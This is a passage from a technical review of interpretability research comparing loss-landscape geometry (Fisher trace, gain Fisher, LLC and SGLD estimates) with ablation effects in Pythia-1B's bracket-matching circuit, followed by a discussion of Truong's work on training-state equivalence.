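where the first is the effect of moving the weight by $\delta$ and the second the effect of deleting the output. Both grow if the input gets larger or later layers become more sensitive to the component, but only the second depends on $w$. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, study the equivalent of $s$ for a transformer's hidden states. They show that near successful predictions, a Fisher matrix on the hidden states determines the curvature of the loss, apart from terms that are small when the loss is low.

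Ji and colleagues compute two quantities from a component's Fisher matrix $F$. The Fisher trace, $A=\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}F$, determines the average effect of small random changes to all the component's weights. The gain Fisher is the curvature along the direction that scales the whole output by $1+g$. In the one-weight example, the Fisher trace is $\tfrac12sx^2$ and the gain Fisher is $sx^2w^2$.

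### Agreement at the final checkpoint

At the end of training, Ji and colleagues estimated an LLC for each component, using a sampler that accepts or rejects each proposed move. The random changes had a standard deviation of 10% of the typical weight in each matrix. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the effects of zero-ablation across all 144 components, 0.51 among the heads and 0.80 among the MLPs. At the temperature they used, the estimates ranked the components almost exactly as the Fisher trace did (correlation 0.997), so the correlation with ablation effects reflects curvature.

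On brackets in natural text, the correlation between the LLC estimates and ablation fell to 0.16, and among the heads it was slightly negative. Ji and colleagues had identified the circuit only on synthetic strings, and their natural sample had 177 scored positions, compared with 5,493 synthetic ones. Scaling each output down by 1% gave a correlation of 0.19, so the size of the intervention does not explain the drop. Ablation tests one direction for each component, whereas the LLC estimate averages over all directions.

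The choice of units for the noise affects the correlations about as much as the choice of text. When the researchers used noise of 0.001 on every weight, instead of noise proportional to each matrix's typical weight, the correlations rose to 0.86 on synthetic strings and 0.56 on natural text. This switch changed both the relative size of the noise in different matrices and its overall strength.

The choice of units can even reverse a trend over training. With noise scaled to the final weights, the Fisher trace of the third layer's MLP fell from 2.80 at initialisation to 0.51 at the end of training. With noise scaled to the weights at each checkpoint, it rose from 0.13 to 0.51. Ji and colleagues use the final weights for their comparisons over training, so that a given displacement is always the same change in the weights. This is reasonable, but a claim that training tightens or loosens the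 constraints on a component needs to include the units.

### Agreement during training

To test whether geometry and causal effect change together, Ji and colleagues computed how much each changed from one checkpoint to the next. They ranked the changes, removed what the clean loss, weight scale and training step could predict, and correlated what remained. For every measure except the Fisher trace, they also removed what the Fisher trace could predict. They used 148 checkpoints for this analysis and the other six to choose settings. The table gives the median correlation over components.

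| Measure | Own ablation effect | Median ablation effect of all components | Own effect, 26 circuit components | Own effect, 118 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Quartic coefficient | −0.07 | – | 0.02 | −0.09 |

A component's Fisher trace tracks the average ablation effect across components as well as it tracks that component's own, so it mostly reflects changes in the whole model. It does carry some component-specific signal. Pairing the trace with the ablation effect of a randomly chosen other component gave a correlation of only 0.26, and for 82% of components the trace matched the component's own ablation effect better than it typically matched another's. For the values themselves rather than their changes, the correlation after the same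 adjustments was only 0.15.

The Fisher trace is not very specific because a component's trace also depends on the weights in other layers. Swapping weights between checkpoints showed that, on average, later layers accounted for 44% of the change in a component's trace, earlier layers for 35%, and the component's own weights for 21%. The traces rose late in training almost entirely because of changes in earlier layers. A rising Fisher trace is therefore weak evidence that training has altered the component itself.

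The gain Fisher is specific to its component and agrees with ablation almost perfectly, but the two tests are nearly the same. Ji and colleagues measure the gain Fisher by scaling a component's output up and down by 0.25% or less, and zero-ablation scales it down by 100%. The agreement shows that a tiny ablation predicts a full one, which is useful because a tiny ablation barely disturbs the network. Ji and colleagues recommend the gain Fisher partly because it doesn't require choosing a value to replace the component's output, but scaling an output towards zero uses zero as the reference value.

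The count of constrained directions is the soft count from the LLC formula at a very low temperature ($tr^2=10^6$, in that formula's notation). It tracked causal change in the other 118 components but hardly at all in the circuit. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component becomes more important as its effects grow along directions that are already constrained. Quadrupling an eigenvalue that was 100 times the threshold quadruples its contribution to the trace but raises its contribution to the count only from 0.495 to 0.499. Their explanation fits the numbers, although they did not follow individual directions over time. The 0.09 is what remains after removing the Fisher trace's contribution, so it indicates that the count adds little information beyond the trace for circuit components. It does not measure how well the count would do alone.

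### Redundant heads

Single-component measurements can fail when several components do the same job. Suppose an output depends on two components with strengths $a$ and $b$ as

$$f(a,b)=a+b-ab,$$

and both strengths are 1. Setting either to zero leaves $f=1$, but setting both to zero gives $f=0$. With $u=a-1$ and $v=b-1$, the squared error in the output is $u^2v^2$, which is zero whenever only one component changes. Both single ablations and single-component curvature therefore miss the dependence on the pair.

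The eight heads in Pythia-1B's first layer came close to this for part of training. The table shows the LLC estimate for all eight heads together and the sum of their separate estimates, alongside how much the model's preference for the correct bracket fell when the researchers ablated the heads.

| Training step | Joint LLC estimate | Sum of separate estimates | Drop from joint ablation | Sum of single drops |
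|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1.07 | 1.09 | 1.38 | −0.08 |
| 32,000 | 1.80 | 1.84 | 2.80 | 0.08 |
| 143,000 | 3.90 | 4.14 | 1.56 | 1.33 |

At step 32,000, ablating all eight heads together did about 36 times as much damage as the summed damage from ablating them individually. Ji and colleagues report that changes in the summed Fisher trace correlated at 0.71 with changes in the summed single ablations, but at only 0.03 with changes in the joint ablation. However, the first correlation uses KL divergence to measure damage, while the second uses the drop in preference. When both use the drop in preference, the correlations are 0.22 and 0.03, and their uncertainty ranges overlap.

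Measuring the group's geometry jointly did not solve the problem either. The joint LLC estimate more than doubled between steps 32,000 and 143,000, while the joint ablation effect fell by almost half. The temperature is probably the reason. At these settings the estimate is close to the Fisher trace, which for a group is exactly the sum of its members' traces, so the estimate can hardly reflect redundancy between members.

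Detecting redundancy requires terms that involve two components at once. Ji and colleagues scaled the outputs of pairs of components together and measured interaction curvature, the part of the joint response that neither component's own response could produce. Two models with identical Fisher matrices can differ in interaction curvature. For 43 pairs from the circuit, including 28 pairs of first-layer heads, it correlated over training at about 0.15 with the joint ablation effect minus the sum of the single effects. The correlation for 43 control pairs was 0.05. The difference held on three new sets of strings, but the correlation is too weak to identify redundant groups from geometry alone.

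### How far SGLD moves the weights

Most published LLC estimates come from SGLD, and Ji and colleagues found that its samples are not local in Pythia-1B. They defined a region in which the network's predictions stay nearly the same, with a KL divergence of at most 0.02, a loss change of at most 0.1 and an accuracy change of at most two percentage points. They then ran SGLD on five components and on the full model at four checkpoints.

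With weak localisation, the chains moved each weight by a median of 4.8 times the typical weight size in its matrix. At the final checkpoint, sampling the full model raised its loss from 1.38 to 10.6, close to the 10.8 expected from guessing at random among its 50,304 tokens. With the standard settings of a widely used software library, the chains still moved weights by 3.0 times the typical size, and none of the 48 chains ended in the region. The added noise is responsible, because with a step size of $10^{-5}$, 160 steps of noise spread each weight by about 0.04 regardless of the loss.

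Stronger localisation does not fix the estimate. Limiting a chain's movement to 5% of the size of a typical weight would require a strength of about $\gamma=700{,}000$, compared with 100 in the standard settings. The loss gradient would then be negligible, and the samples would reflect only the Gaussian. Ji and colleagues therefore sampled random weight changes directly, discarded those outside the region, and reweighted the rest to represent the posterior.

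Part of this criticism is specific to the experiment. With the standard settings, at least 21 of the 24 LLC estimates were negative because the chains lowered the loss on the sampled strings. This is a known problem when chains start away from a minimum, which is unsurprising for a general language model on a narrow bracket task. The distance the chains move is a more general concern. For example, Baker and colleagues' localising strength of 300 lets a weight in a flat direction spread by about 0.06, although their model was smaller and its weights may have had a different typical size. An estimate from chains that move far can still usefully measure robustness to large changes, but it doesn't describe the loss landscape immediately around the trained network.

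### Whether anything lies beyond curvature

Inside the region, Ji and colleagues found that the loss is almost exactly quadratic. Under noise of size $r$, the first correction to the quadratic term $Ar^2$ in the average KL divergence $\bar K(r)$ is $Br^4$, where $B$ is the quartic coefficient. Comparing two noise levels isolates it, because the quadratic terms cancel:

$$\bar K(r)-4\bar K(r/2)\approx\tfrac34\,B\,r^4.$$

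The quadratic term alone predicted the average divergence to within 0.04% when the noise was 2.5% of a typical weight. The error was 0.65% when the noise was 10% of a typical weight, and reached 10% only when the noise was 40%. At that noise level, fewer than a fifth of the component–checkpoint pairs had every draw inside the region.

This result alone would not show that the LLC gives no information beyond the Fisher matrix. Suppose a loss contains $\tfrac12u^2$ for each of 1,000 weights and $v^4$ for each of 1,000 others. At $r=0.01$, the quartic terms make up 0.06% of the average loss, but the LLC is 750, while half the number of nonzero eigenvalues is 500. The two differ only at a low temperature, when the posterior has narrowed along the steep directions and the flat ones dominate.

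Ji and colleagues tested lower temperatures for 33 components at 28 checkpoints. They sampled from the Gaussian posterior predicted from the Fisher matrix and calculated the correction from the rest of the loss. At the lowest temperature, with $r=0.0125$ and $tr^2=10^4$, the median correction was 0.032% of the estimate. In the invented example, the same settings would give a correction of almost 40%. Within the range they could test, the LLC estimate for a component of Pythia-1B is nearly the same as the value calculated from its Fisher spectrum.

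However, the true LLC is a limit, and the count was still growing about fourfold for each tenfold increase in $t$ between $tr^2=10^4$ and $10^6$, because the Fisher spectrum has no gap between large and small eigenvalues. Ji and colleagues also tried direct sampling at very low temperatures, but the chains failed their convergence checks. Neither method has therefore measured the exponent in Watanabe's theory.

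In theory, curvature alone is not enough to determine a region's free energy. Lau and colleagues point out that the usual Hessian formula is valid only for a benign kind of degeneracy. Ji and colleagues give the example of the loss $(y+x^2)^2$, which has an LLC of 1/2. If $y$ belongs to another component and is held at zero, the remaining loss is $x^4$, which has an LLC of 1/4 and no curvature at its minimum. Restricting the measurement to one component can therefore create degeneracy that the full network does not have.

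Empirical evidence also supports sampling. In their small language model, Wang and colleagues found that the LLC gave a clearer picture of development than the Hessian trace, although the trace was easier to tune. They argue that agreement between the two is informative because the trace uses second derivatives at one point and the LLC uses first derivatives at many, so the two methods are unlikely to share errors. Hitchcock and Hoogland showed that the samplers can also recover known values in deep linear networks. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the LLC is defined only at minima but apply the estimator throughout training. These arguments predate the measurements in Pythia-1B and do not cover how far the samples move.

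The SGLD estimates in Pythia-1B did contain information that the local measurements lacked. During training, a linear probe became better at reading the distance to the most recent unmatched opening bracket from the residual stream. After adjustment, the probe's performance had a correlation of 0.46 with the SGLD estimates, −0.23 with the Fisher trace and 0.06 with the quartic coefficient. But changes in the SGLD estimates and the probe's performance between neighbouring checkpoints had a correlation of only 0.02, so the estimates shared a slow trend with the probe but did not show when it improved. The SGLD estimates also had a correlation of 0.50 with the quartic coefficient, which had a weak negative correlation with ablation effects. The information that the SGLD estimates contain beyond curvature does not identify the components that matter for closing brackets.

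### Whether the same response means the same training state

Ji and colleagues studied a single training run. Comparing separately trained networks by their geometry also requires that the same measurement mean the same thing in each network. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, tested a version of this requirement using general descriptions of a network's weights, activations and gradients instead of the LLC. He treats two checkpoints as equivalent if they respond alike to a given intervention in training over a given length of time as training continues.

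Such a definition is useful only if the response is reproducible. Truong trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97 and selected 114 checkpoints from 20 new runs. At each checkpoint, he tripled the weight decay for 200 steps and compared the test loss at step 500 with that of an undisturbed copy trained on the same batches. He repeated this three times per checkpoint with different batches. The share of the variation that came from differences between checkpoints, after removing the effects of the run, was

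$$\rho=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{checkpoint}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{checkpoint}}+\sigma^2_{\text{continuation}}}=\frac{0.133}{0.133+0.009}=0.93.$$

The response was therefore highly reproducible at 500 steps. The ratio fell to 0.59 at 1,000 steps and 0.53 at 2,000, because random differences between continuations grew faster than differences between checkpoints.

Truong then used 15 descriptors, such as the spread of a weight matrix's singular values and the angle between the gradient and the weights. Weight norm, training loss and test loss explained about 90% of the variation in a typical descriptor. The remaining variation still helped predict how a checkpoint's response differed from its run's average, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.46 on held-out runs.

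The evidence for the descriptors was much weaker across runs. Truong used them to match each checkpoint with one from a separately trained run that was expected to respond similarly. Matching on the descriptors as well as the weight norm and losses, rather than on the norm and losses alone, reduced the difference in response by 16.1%. In a control, he kept the part of each descriptor that the norm and losses predict and shuffled the rest between runs. The median reduction was still 12.9%, and 30% of the shuffled versions did at least as well as the real descriptors.

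Truong argues that the test was sensitive enough because it detected an artificial signal that he added to the descriptors. But it did so reliably only once that signal was about 7.7 times as strong as the corresponding signal in the real descriptors, so it could easily have missed a real effect of the size he measured within runs. His data are therefore only weak evidence that the descriptors cannot match checkpoints across runs, though they do not establish that the descriptors can.

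Two networks that respond equally to an intervention are not necessarily in the same state. Two checkpoints might respond identically to extra weight decay but differently to new data, and Truong treats agreement under one intervention only as local evidence. A stronger approach, which he proposes but has not tried, would record each checkpoint's responses to several interventions and use them to predict its response to another.
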